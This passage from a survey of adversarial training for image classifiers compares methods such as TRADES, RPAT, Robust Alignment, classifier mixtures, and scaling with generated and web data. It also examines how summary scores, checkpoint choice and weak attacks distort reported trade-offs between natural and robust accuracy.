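Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered natural accuracy by 2.1 points and robust accuracy by 0.5 points. Values of 4, 5 and 6 were all worse than 2 on both measures. Raising β from 2 to 3 improved robust accuracy by only 0.09 points, or nine images in 10,000, and lowered natural accuracy by 0.86 points. Wu and colleagues tried nothing below 2, so a lower value might have been better.

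The best β also depends on the network. According to Wu and colleagues, earlier work found that β = 5 gave WideResNets their highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Using that value for the transformer would have given it a worse trade-off between natural and robust accuracy than the best it could achieve.

Other settings matter as much. At β = 5, giving the correct label a training target slightly below 100% (label smoothing of 0.1) raised the transformer's natural accuracy from 92.72% to 93.03% and its robust accuracy from 70.52% to 71.07%. Switching the transformer's optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) from stochastic gradient descent to Lion raised its natural accuracy from 75.06% to 94.35%. The same switch changed a WideResNet-28-10's natural accuracy by only 0.03 points. Almost any new method would have looked like a large improvement over a transformer trained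 with stochastic gradient descent.

### Guidance from a naturally trained network

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, train two networks side by side. The natural network sees unaltered images and learns from their labels. The robust network sees attacked copies and learns to reproduce the scores that the natural network gives the originals. For each image, the two networks together minimise

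$$\text{MSE}\big(z_{\text{rob}}(x'),\, z_{\text{nat}}(x)\big) + \text{CE}\big(p_{\text{nat}}(x),\, y\big)$$

where z stands for the class scores before their conversion into probabilities and MSE is the mean squared difference. The first term adjusts both networks, so the natural one moves towards scores that the robust one can match. After training, only the robust network is needed.

A label only identifies a picture as a dog, while the natural network's scores also indicate that this dog looks more like a cat than like a truck. Cui and colleagues suggest that this information helps the robust network avoid gross confusions between classes. When they added a label loss for the robust network as well, its accuracy under PGD fell by 2 points and its natural accuracy hardly changed.

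The method was compared with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. All the networks below are WideResNet-34-10s, and their robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack.

| Method | CIFAR-10 natural | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 natural | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 48.11% | 62.37% | 22.24% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 52.64% | 56.50% | 26.87% |
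| Guidance alone | 88.22% | 52.86% | 70.03% | 27.05% |
| Guidance with the TRADES penalty, β = 6 | 81.98% | 53.14% | 60.43% | 29.34% |

Compared with TRADES at β = 6, guidance alone raised natural accuracy by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.5 points on CIFAR-100, and robust accuracy by about 0.2 points on both. On CIFAR-10, TRADES at β = 1 had slightly higher natural accuracy than the guided network. But linear interpolation between the two TRADES results gives about 48.6% robust accuracy at the guided network's natural accuracy, more than 4 points below the guided network's robust accuracy.

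Adding the penalty back restores the trade-off. On CIFAR-10 it lowered natural accuracy by 6.2 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.3, and on CIFAR-100 it lowered natural accuracy by 9.6 points and raised robust accuracy by 2.3. Guidance also leaves much of the original loss in natural accuracy, since an ordinarily trained network of the same design reaches 95.80% on CIFAR-10 and 78.76% on CIFAR-100. The second network makes training take more computation, so the comparison holds the data and the final network fixed but not the computation.

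### Fine-tuning a naturally trained network

Adversarial training can also start from a naturally trained network. Hou and colleagues first train a network on unaltered images, then continue with equal numbers of unaltered and attacked ones, using an attack that concentrates on the most influential pixels. They aim to increase robustness as much as they can without lowering natural accuracy, and they report a large increase. They are in effect choosing a point near the high-natural-accuracy end of the trade-off frontier.

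In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) run one epoch of adversarial training on a pretrained network, record which weights receive the largest gradients, and then fine-tune only the top 5%. In one vision transformer, those 5% received 67.7% of the total gradient. Updating them alone gave that transformer higher robust accuracy than updating every weight. In two other transformers, robust accuracy was almost as high as with every weight updated.

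Natural and robust accuracy were also both about 3 points higher than with LoRA, a popular method that trains small added matrices. LoRA is a weak baseline here because it usually gives less robustness than full adversarial training. The selected weights also affect natural accuracy as well as robustness. Setting them to zero in a trained network cut robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70% and natural accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%.

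### Smoother changes and weaker attacks near the boundary

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, first compared an adversarially trained network's class scores for each image before and after an attack. On average, the scores changed less for images that the network got wrong under attack than for those it got right. They concluded that training had made the scores for the misclassified images too constant, so the network could not use those images to place its decision boundary.

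The smaller change in scores may simply reflect where these images lie relative to the boundary, rather than excessive learning. An image near the boundary needs only a small change to cross it, and the failures include images that the network misclassified before any attack.

The remedy, RPAT, can be judged separately from this diagnosis. It adds a penalty to adversarial training that involves a third image, m, halfway between the original x and its attacked copy x′:

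$$\text{MSE}\left(\frac{z(m)-z(x)}{0.5},\; \frac{z(x')-z(m)}{0.5}\right)$$

RPAT penalises uneven change in the output between the original and attacked images, rather than the size of the change, as TRADES does. Suppose the attack lowers the correct class's score from 4 to 1. If the score at the image halfway between the two is 2.5, the score falls equally in both halves and RPAT's penalty is zero. If it is 3.8, almost all of the fall happens in the second half and the penalty is large.

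Robust Alignment, the method of Wang and colleagues, has a similar aim. One of its two techniques is to train on boundary images with only a tenth of the usual attack budget. The network classifies these images correctly, but an attack of that size can make the network misclassify them. In an experiment, weakening the training attack on boundary images hardly affected robust accuracy, while weakening it on the other images greatly reduced robust accuracy. Perturbing the boundary images slightly also gave better natural accuracy than leaving them unperturbed. The technique fits the proposal by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli that adversarial training creates excessive margins.

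The method's second part takes two randomly cropped or flipped versions of each image, attacks both, and blends the results into one picture. A penalty then encourages the network's output for this picture to match its outputs for the two unattacked versions, blended in the same proportions.

The two papers report identical averages for their baselines, so their results are comparable. Each cell shows a ResNet-18's natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, then its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, both in per cent. Consistency training is adversarial training that also encourages similar outputs for two attacked versions of the same image.

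| Starting method | Alone | With RPAT | With Robust Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.92 / 46.74 | 83.20 / 48.00 | 83.69 / 47.94 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 79.67 / 47.62 | 80.02 / 47.47 | not tested |
| MART | 77.93 / 46.70 | 75.44 / 47.03 | 79.70 / 47.50 |
| Consistency training | 83.42 / 47.72 | 84.12 / 48.98 | not tested |

RPAT improved both natural and robust accuracy when Wang and Liu added it to adversarial training or consistency training. Adding it to MART lowered natural accuracy by 2.5 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.3 points, while adding it to TRADES slightly raised natural accuracy and slightly lowered robust accuracy. Across three datasets and these four starting methods, both accuracies rose in 9 of 12 cases with L-infinity attacks and in 11 of 12 with L2 attacks.

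Robust Alignment raised both natural and robust accuracy in its two comparisons. On a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, it improved robust accuracy by 0.80 points over adversarial training, but natural accuracy by only 0.05. These gains are small compared with the 7.9 points of natural accuracy that Mądry and colleagues' network lost.

### What a summary score can hide

Wang and Liu also added RPAT to ReBAT, a stronger method from 2023, and called the combination RPAT++. ReBAT treats training as a contest between the network and the attacker, tries to keep the two in balance, and averages the network's weights over the course of training. An optional version strengthens the training attack partway through, for example by raising its budget to 10/255. All four methods below used the same data and the same kind of 18-layer network, and were tested with AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8/255.

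| Method | Natural | Robust | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBAT | 82.09% | 50.72% | 66.41 | 62.70 |
| RPAT++ | 82.63% | 51.00% | 66.82 | 63.07 |
| ReBAT, stronger training attack | 77.57% | 50.91% | 64.24 | 61.47 |
| RPAT++, stronger training attack | 79.25% | 51.25% | 65.25 | 62.25 |

RPAT++ raised natural accuracy by 0.54 points and robust accuracy by 0.28 points. Training ReBAT with a stronger attack lowered its natural accuracy by 4.52 points and raised its robust accuracy by 0.19 points.

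Papers often combine the two accuracies into one score. The arithmetic mean is half their sum. The harmonic mean, which Wang and Liu report as the natural-robustness ratio (NRR), is

$$\text{NRR} = \frac{2 \times \text{natural} \times \text{robust}}{\text{natural} + \text{robust}}$$

The harmonic mean of ReBAT's natural accuracy (82.09%) and robust accuracy (50.72%) is 2 × 82.09 × 50.72 / 132.81 = 62.70%. The harmonic mean penalises a large gap between the two accuracies more than the arithmetic mean does. An ordinarily trained network with 95% natural and 0% robust accuracy has an arithmetic mean of 47.5% but a harmonic mean of zero.

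The arithmetic mean weights natural and robust accuracy equally. Near ReBAT's results of 82.09% natural and 50.72% robust accuracy, a one-point gain in robust accuracy raises the harmonic mean (NRR) as much as a gain of about 2.6 points in natural accuracy, because the ratio of their effects is the square of 82.09/50.72. A network with 77.57% natural and 52.61% robust accuracy would have the same NRR as ReBAT, so a reader comparing only NRR would miss the loss of 4.5 points in natural accuracy.

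A change to a training method can also raise the arithmetic mean of natural and robust accuracy while lowering their harmonic mean. When Wang and Liu added RPAT to TRADES, natural accuracy rose by 0.35 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.15. The arithmetic mean rose from 63.65 to 63.75, while the harmonic mean fell from 59.61 to 59.59. Whether the change was worth making depends on how often the classifier will face an attacker, which neither mean takes into account.

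A method can have the highest average of natural and robust accuracy without having the highest value of either. Wang and colleagues compared Robust Alignment with nine other methods on CIFAR-100. Robust Alignment had the highest arithmetic mean, 42.09%, with 58.53% natural accuracy and 25.65% robust accuracy. Three of the other methods had higher natural accuracy, a different three had higher robust accuracy, and the remaining three were lower on both.

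### Checkpoints, repeated runs and attacks

Because of robust overfitting, results depend on when training stops. Wang and Liu saved the network at intervals and reported the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, so they did not use AutoAttack to select it. At the end of training, RPAT++ has 82.76% natural and 50.71% robust accuracy, compared with 82.05% and 50.70% for ReBAT. Relative to the selected checkpoints, the gain in natural accuracy grows to 0.71 points, but the gain in robust accuracy shrinks to 0.01 points.

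The selected checkpoint is not always better than the final one. With the stronger training attack, ReBAT's final network reached 78.82% natural and 51.09% robust accuracy, beating its selected checkpoint on both. Selecting a checkpoint by its score on the test images would also inflate the reported accuracy. The WideResNet recipe that Wu and colleagues adapted avoids this by using 1,024 held-out training images to select the checkpoint, although they used the last checkpoint instead.

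Training the same network twice gives slightly different accuracies because the starting weights and image order are random. Wang and Liu averaged three runs but did not report the spread between them. For the four starting methods in the earlier table, Wang and colleagues report spreads of 0.2 to 0.4 points in both accuracies. If ReBAT and RPAT++ vary by about 0.3 points between runs, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.25 points. The robust gain of 0.28 points is then hard to distinguish from chance, while the natural gain of 0.54 points is about twice the standard error.

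The later paper lists RPAT at 82.27% natural and 50.75% robust accuracy on the same dataset and type of network, only 0.18 and 0.03 points above ReBAT. That entry may be a different run or variant, but the discrepancy is almost as large as the original advantage. Robust Alignment has a clearer lead when built on ReBAT, at 82.76% and 51.65%.

A method can appear to trade natural accuracy for robustness under one attack but be worse on both measures under a stronger one. The version of Robust Alignment based on MART had natural accuracy 4 points lower than the version based on adversarial training. Its robust accuracy was slightly higher under ten steps of PGD (54.87% compared with 54.55%) but lower under AutoAttack (47.50% compared with 47.94%). PGD, the weaker attack, also exaggerated the benefit of guidance. On CIFAR-100, the guided network's lead in robust accuracy over TRADES at β = 6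 was 2.1 points under PGD but 0.2 under AutoAttack.

### Mixing two classifiers at test time

Another approach leaves both networks as they are and combines their answers. If the natural classifier outputs the probabilities p_nat and the robust classifier outputs p_rob, the mixture outputs

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x) = (1-w)\,p_{\text{nat}}(x) + w\,p_{\text{rob}}(x)$$

where w is the weight on the robust classifier. The method relies on a difference in confidence. Robust classifiers tend to be more confident when they are right, even under attack, than when they are wrong on unaltered images.

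For example, a mixture might classify a picture of a dog using a weight of w = 0.8 for the robust classifier's probabilities and 0.2 for the natural classifier's. Without an attack, the robust classifier might wrongly give "cat" 40% and "dog" 35%, while the natural classifier gives "dog" 100%. The mixture then gives "dog" 48% and "cat" 32%, which corrects the mistake. Under attack, the natural classifier could give "cat" 100%, while the robust one gives "dog" 60% and "cat" 25%. The mixture then gives "dog" 48% and "cat" 40%, so the attack fails.

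A mixture that gives weight w to the robust classifier and 1 − w to the natural one always keeps the robust classifier's answer if that classifier's top two probabilities differ by more than (1 − w)/w. For w = 0.8, that is 25 percentage points. For w = 0.5, the gap would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible, so the mixture has this protection only when w is above 0.5. Raising w further gives more protection under attack but lets the natural classifier correct fewer mistakes, so an operator can trade one accuracy for the other without retraining.

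*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) widens the difference in confidence before mixing. It transforms the robust classifier's scores so that confident predictions become more confident and uncertain ones less so. A search over 512 combinations chooses the transformation's three parameters together with w. The search minimises the share of the robust classifier's mistakes on unaltered images that are too confident for the natural classifier to correct. It also requires a set share of the correct answers under attack to stay confident enough that mixing does not overturn them.

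On CIFAR-100, the mixture had 7.86 points more natural accuracy than the best single robust classifier and 0.87 points less robust accuracy. This is still a trade-off, but a much better one than raising β usually gives. The mixture also changes more than the training method, because it runs two networks and its natural classifier can benefit from training on a larger dataset. A fair comparison would use a single robust network with the same data and total size.

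Adaptive smoothing, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, varies the weight w from image to image. In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) train a third network to recognise signs of an attack and shift weight to the robust classifier when it finds them. On CIFAR-100 the system reached 85.21% natural accuracy, ten points higher than any model then on RobustBench, and 38.72% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

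Mixtures need to be tested with attacks designed for them. MixedNUTS rounds the natural classifier's output to complete certainty, which removes the gradient that most attacks follow, so Bai and colleagues tested it with versions of AutoAttack that work around the rounding. Adaptive smoothing gives the attacker the third network as another target, because a perturbation that also fools this network keeps weight on the vulnerable classifier. Attackers had defeated an earlier detector of this kind by targeting it and the classifier together. Bai and colleagues therefore trained their detector on attacks aimed at the whole system, but they acknowledge that a detector may miss types of attack absent from its training.

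## Benchmark results and scaling studies with more data and larger models

Changes to the training method have usually moved natural and robust accuracy by a few points at most, often in opposite directions. More training images and larger networks have raised both by much more. Between 2020 and 2023, CIFAR-10 results for one network design, WideResNet-70-16, rose by 8.0 points in natural accuracy and 13.6 points in robust accuracy.

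### From unlabelled photographs to generated images

The first large gains came from training on extra images without labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with robust self-training, the method that Raghunathan and colleagues analysed for linear models. Their WideResNet-28-10 has 89.69% natural and 59.53% robust accuracy on RobustBench. The TRADES network from the same year, trained without extra images, has 84.92% natural and 53.08% robust accuracy. The two networks also differ in depth, so the extra images may not explain the whole difference.

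Several teams trained WideResNet-70-16 with different extra images, so their results can be compared more closely. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, that Croce and colleagues list.

| Extra training images | CIFAR-10 natural | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 natural | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 85.29 | 57.14 | 60.86 | 30.03 |
| Real photographs (2020) | 91.10 | 65.87 | 69.15 | 36.88 |
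| 1 million generated (2021) | 88.54 | 64.20 | 63.56 | 34.64 |
| 100 million generated (2021) | 88.74 | 66.10 | – | – |
| 50 million generated, better generator (2023) | 93.25 | 70.69 | 75.22 | 42.66 |

The top two rows come from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. On CIFAR-10, extra photographs raised natural accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7 points. On CIFAR-100, they raised natural accuracy by 8.3 points and robust accuracy by 6.9 points.

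From 2021, researchers replaced the extra photographs with images from diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures by gradually removing the noise. Using 100 million generated images instead of 1 million raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.9 points but natural accuracy by only 0.2. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used 50 million images from a better generator and gained about 4.5 points on both. According to Wu and colleagues, the batch size and number of epochs were the same as in the experiment with 100 million images. Image quality therefore probably mattered more than the number of images, though other settings may have differed.

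RobustBench does not count generated images as extra data, since a generator can be trained on the original training photographs alone. Images from such a generator add no new information about the world, but they give the classifier more pictures to train on, so it is less able to memorise the same 50,000 images and their perturbed copies. This fits the evidence that much of the lost accuracy comes from overfitting.

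### Mixing real and generated images

Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images and kept the other settings fixed. They trained ViT-B/2, the smaller of their two vision transformers, for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 50 million generated images. They measured robust accuracy with 40-step PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack, so these figures are probably a point or two too high for comparison with the leaderboard.

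| Share of generated images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 40% | 93.00% | 70.01% |
| 60% | 93.62% | 72.27% |
| 80% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

With 90% generated images, natural accuracy was 17.2 points higher than with CIFAR-10 alone, and robust accuracy was 16.9 points higher. Raising the share of generated images from zero to 10% produced more than two thirds of the gain in natural accuracy. If an epoch is 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, training without generated images used each photograph 1,000 times, while training with 90% generated images used each photograph about 100 times and each generated image about once.

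Part of this gain comes from a weak starting point. Without extra images, the WideResNet-70-16 in the earlier table reached 85.29% natural accuracy, 8 points more than the transformer, and slightly higher robust accuracy under a stronger attack. Nearly half of the transformer's gain in natural accuracy therefore only brought it level with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Wu and colleagues attribute the low baseline to transformers' tendency to overfit small datasets. They also tested the final checkpoint without early stopping, which probably made the overfitting worse.

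When generated images were plentiful, real images contributed almost nothing directly to accuracy. Removing the last 10% of real images changed natural accuracy by 0.01 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.21 points, or 21 test images.

### Larger networks and longer training

Wu and colleagues then trained a larger network for longer, this time testing with AutoAttack. ViT-B/2 has 85 million parameters and ViT-L/2 has 302 million.

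| Network | Epochs | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The larger network, ViT-L/2, had 0.4 points higher natural accuracy and 0.9 points higher robust accuracy than the smaller one. Training the smaller network three times as long raised its natural accuracy by 0.6 points and its robust accuracy by 1.2 points. The two changes required about the same computation, because each training step takes a little over three times as long with ViT-L/2, so longer training was the better use of computation at this scale. Combining the larger network with five times the epochs raised natural accuracy by 1.4 points and robust accuracy by 3.7 points, and took about 16 times the original training time.

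These gains are much smaller than those from the first generated images. Both accuracies rose at every step, so the gains did not come from trading one for the other. Raising the TRADES weight β for the same transformer still lowered natural accuracy, which shows that the trade-off remained even with more data and computation.

The transformer's contribution is harder to isolate because Wu and colleagues also changed the optimiser, the label smoothing and β. ViT-B/2 beat the 2023 WideResNet-70-16 by 1.1 points of natural accuracy and 0.6 points of robust accuracy, with under a third of the parameters, the same 50 million generated images and the same number of epochs. On CIFAR-100, ViT-L/2 reached 82.45% natural and 44.07% robust accuracy after 6,000 epochs. Its natural accuracy was 7.2 points higher than the WideResNet's, but its robust accuracy was only 1.4 points higher.

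### A scaling law for adversarial training

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and training data. Bartoldson and colleagues derived such laws for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. With rare exceptions, each network saw each image only once, so training on more images meant training on more new data.

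They also varied the quality of the images, which they measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). The FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values are better. Their generators ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. One of their formulas can be written as

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{c}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+F)^{e}$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and F their FID. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the runs.

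The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The last term is a floor that neither a larger network nor more images can lower. Poor images raise this floor and make each additional image less useful. With perfect images, F is zero and the floor is E.

Bartoldson and colleagues put E, the loss floor with perfect images, at 0.48. For one of their better generators, with an FID of 1.76, the floor is 0.56. They predict that the best network trainable on its images with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, thousands of times what their best network used, would have a loss of 0.61. Even unlimited further computation could therefore lower the loss by only 0.05, while perfect images would lower it by 0.08 with the same 10²⁵ operations.

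The formula also gives the best way to divide compute between network size and number of images. With good images, ten times as much compute is best used on a network about 3.0 times as large and 3.3 times as many images. By this standard, the WideResNet-70-16 of 2023 was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with a WideResNet-82-8, which had 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and took no more compute to train. Its robust accuracy was 0.9 points higher, at 71.59%, and its natural accuracy was 0.14 points lower, at 93.11%. The new network was also trained on higher-quality generated images, so the change in size doesn't account for the whole gain.

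The network used in the human study, a WideResNet-94-16, was trained with a larger budget on 500 million samples and reached 73.71% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is predicted to plateau near 90%, however much computation goes into training. Reaching that plateau would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That is roughly a billion times the computation used for the best network, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the data-centre chips current in 2024.

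The exact numbers are open to doubt, partly because the estimate extrapolates across about nine orders of magnitude. The formula also fitted poorly when Bartoldson and colleagues included their lowest-quality images. They needed a more complicated formula to cover the whole range, although its predictions were similar. Every network in the study was a WideResNet. The ViT-L/2 of Wu and colleagues later beat the WideResNet-94-16 by 2.1 points of natural accuracy and 1.3 points of robust accuracy after the same number of epochs, with fewer parameters and slightly lower-quality images. A different architecture can therefore change the constants, and perhaps the compute needed to reach the plateau.

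The more important limitation for the trade-off is that the law predicts only the total TRADES loss, with β fixed at 5. A lower total could come from either of the loss's two terms, so the law does not predict how much natural accuracy a network at the plateau would have, or whether the gap to ordinary training would close.

### ImageNet and images from the web

CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and most of the extra training data used with them is synthetic. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used larger photographs in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, training vision transformers on up to about a billion images from the web. These images have captions instead of class labels, so the network learns to match each attacked image to a separate text network's encoding of its caption.

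Their method, AdvXL, reduces the computation this requires by starting with shrunken images and an attack of one or two steps, then training briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet against a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 budget. ImageNet-1K is the usual training set of 1.28 million photographs, and ImageNet-21K is a larger collection of about 13 million that includes it.

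| Network | Training images | Relative computation | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1K | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1K | 11.4 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, same training length | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 6.8 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 16.2 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
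| ViT-L/16 | Plus 400 million web images | 17.6 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | Plus about 1 billion web images | 77.2 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

The fairest test of data alone compares ViT-L/16 models trained for the same length on ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-21K. Using ImageNet-21K, the more varied collection, raised natural accuracy by 1.0 point and robust accuracy by 1.4 points with no extra computation. Training longer on it added another 1.4 and 2.2 points, respectively. Larger networks needed more data before their size helped much with robustness. On ImageNet-1K, moving from ViT-L/16 to ViT-H/14 more than tripled the computation but raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points. The same change raised it by 2.2 points on ImageNet-21K.

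From the first row to the last, natural accuracy rose by 10.3 points and robust accuracy by 15.7. The largest AdvXL network, ViT-g/14, which has about a billion parameters, reached 83.9% natural accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. These results are 5.0 and 11.4 points above those of the best earlier model in the comparison, but ViT-g/14 used about 12 times as much computation.

Scale without adversarial training does not have this effect. OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained in the ordinary way on 400 million captioned images, has zero robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that larger networks and datasets reduced the success rate of attacks across 36 vision models, but the attacks were random perturbations, masks, corruptions and changes of style, which are much easier to resist than worst-case perturbations.

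In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP-type model adversarially from the beginning on about a billion web images. Their model, ΔCLIP, classifies ImageNet images by choosing the class name that best matches each image, without training on ImageNet's labels. Its natural accuracy is 74.8% and its robust accuracy is 60.0%, compared with 76.6% and 0% for OpenAI's CLIP.

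That 1.8-point loss probably understates the effect of adversarial training, because ΔCLIP is larger than OpenAI's model and was trained on more images. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same images, would probably be more accurate than OpenAI's. The difference in accuracy also varies greatly between test sets. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that ordinary networks often misclassify, ΔCLIP is 46.1% accurate and OpenAI's model is 77.5% accurate. On sketches of ImageNet classes, ΔCLIP is more accurate by 7.3 points.

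### How much natural accuracy is still missing

RobustBench no longer has the strongest results. Its newest model dated from 2024 when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed it in July 2026. The table compares the leaderboard's highest robust accuracy, after any stronger attacks, with the results from Wu and colleagues and AdvXL. Each cell gives natural accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent.

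| Dataset and budget | Most robust RobustBench entry | Stronger result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68 / 73.71 | 95.76 / 74.97 (ViT-L/2) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.22 / 42.66 | 82.45 / 44.07 (ViT-L/2) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.62 / 59.68 | 83.9 / 71.0 (ViT-g/14) |

The CIFAR-10 transformer has higher natural accuracy than the leaderboard's ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10, which reaches 94.78%. Adversarial training may still have reduced the transformer's natural accuracy, because a ViT-L/2 trained ordinarily on the same images might score even higher. Neither Wu and colleagues nor the AdvXL paper reports results for such a model.

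VanillaBench compares the natural accuracy of almost every adversarially trained model on RobustBench with the accuracy its architecture reaches under ordinary training. Bunzel found average losses of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. For about half of the models, no ordinary-training figure existed for the exact architecture, so Bunzel used the figure for a related one.

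The CIFAR-100 average is too high because one of these substitutes is wrong. VanillaBench compares a WideResNet-70-16 that is 75.13% accurate on CIFAR-100 with a reference of 95.34%, which is the accuracy of a smaller WideResNet on CIFAR-10. With exact matches only, the average loss is 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, 7.9 on CIFAR-10, and still 8.5 on ImageNet, where all the matches were exact.

Averages over many years of models are also weak evidence about current models. The next table pairs individual networks of the same design. The ordinary accuracies come from VanillaBench and RobustBench, and from Cui and colleagues for WideResNet-34-10.

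| Dataset | Network | Extra images in adversarial training | Ordinary natural accuracy | Adversarial natural accuracy | Loss in points | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 95.80% | 85.31% | 10.5 | 57.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million generated | 96.00% | 92.44% | 3.6 | 67.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 78.76% | 65.76% | 13.0 | 31.91% |
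| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 50 million generated | 80.75% | 72.58% | 8.2 | 38.77% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | None | 76.52% | 64.02% | 12.5 | 34.96% |

With generated images, the loss of natural accuracy was about a third as large on CIFAR-10 and less than two thirds as large on CIFAR-100, while robust accuracy was 7 to 10 points higher. The size of the loss depends on which ordinarily trained network is used as the reference. Compared with RobustBench's own WideResNet-28-10, the CIFAR-10 loss is 2.3 points instead of 3.6. The ordinarily trained networks did not use the generated images, so if such images also help ordinary training, a comparison with equal data would show a larger loss.

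Where the trade-off is inherent in the data, each level of robust accuracy has a maximum natural accuracy that more training data cannot raise. The ViT-L/2 result shows that a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 75% robust accuracy can misclassify as few as 4.2% of unaltered images. Unless AutoAttack missed many adversarial examples, the inherent loss at that level of robustness is therefore at most about 4 points. The network of Tsipras and colleagues lost 12.6 points at the same perturbation budget, so most of its loss must have come from limited data, the network or the training.

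In the model of Chen and colleagues, more data widens the gap between ordinary and adversarial training when the attack can reverse most of the useful features. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the gap narrows with more data, which is evidence against that prediction. Some features may still be too weak to survive the attack, and these could explain part of the remaining gap.

None of these results put an upper limit on how much natural accuracy a more robust classifier would lose. A classifier with 90% robust accuracy might have to give up more natural accuracy than one with 75%, and no existing network is close enough to 90% to test that.

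### What leaderboards cannot separate

Each leaderboard result depends on a whole training recipe, so two entries can't be assumed to lie on the same trade-off frontier. For example, one WideResNet-28-10 entry on RobustBench has 93.69% natural and 63.89% robust accuracy, while another has 92.44% and 67.31%. The first used 10 million generated images and the second used 20 million, and their training objectives also differ. The leaderboard doesn't show whether the first recipe would match the second with the same images.

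Another hidden difference between results is the amount of computation used in training. Wu and colleagues' results for ViT-B/2 differ by 1.2 points of robust accuracy because of training length alone, which is as much as many new methods gain. Researchers also choose what to optimise, and because the leaderboard ranks models by robust accuracy, it is reasonable to submit one that gives up natural accuracy for a higher rank. Bunzel found that the average natural accuracy of new CIFAR-10 entries fell from 87.1% in 2018 to 84.6% in 2020, then rose to 93.2% in 2023.

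Some apparent records in robust accuracy arise because the attack used in the test is too weak. MeanSparse, a step added to trained networks to suppress small variations in their features, seemed to raise the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 network under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. A stronger attack lowered the result to 73.10%, below that of the network without MeanSparse. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench shows that the same kind of attack lowered the MeanSparse result from 44.78% to 42.25%, again slightly below that of the original network. VanillaBench still uses the higher figures and lists MeanSparse as the most robust model on both datasets.

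## Federated simulations without shared data

In the benchmark studies, more training images raised both natural and robust accuracy, but every experiment used images stored in one place. Hospitals, banks and phone users often cannot pool their images. Federated learning trains one model across several such data holders, called clients, who send model weights to a server without sharing their images. Each client trains on a small and often unbalanced part of the data, so if limited data causes much of the loss in accuracy, federated adversarial training should lose more accuracy than centralised adversarial training.

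### Local training and averaging

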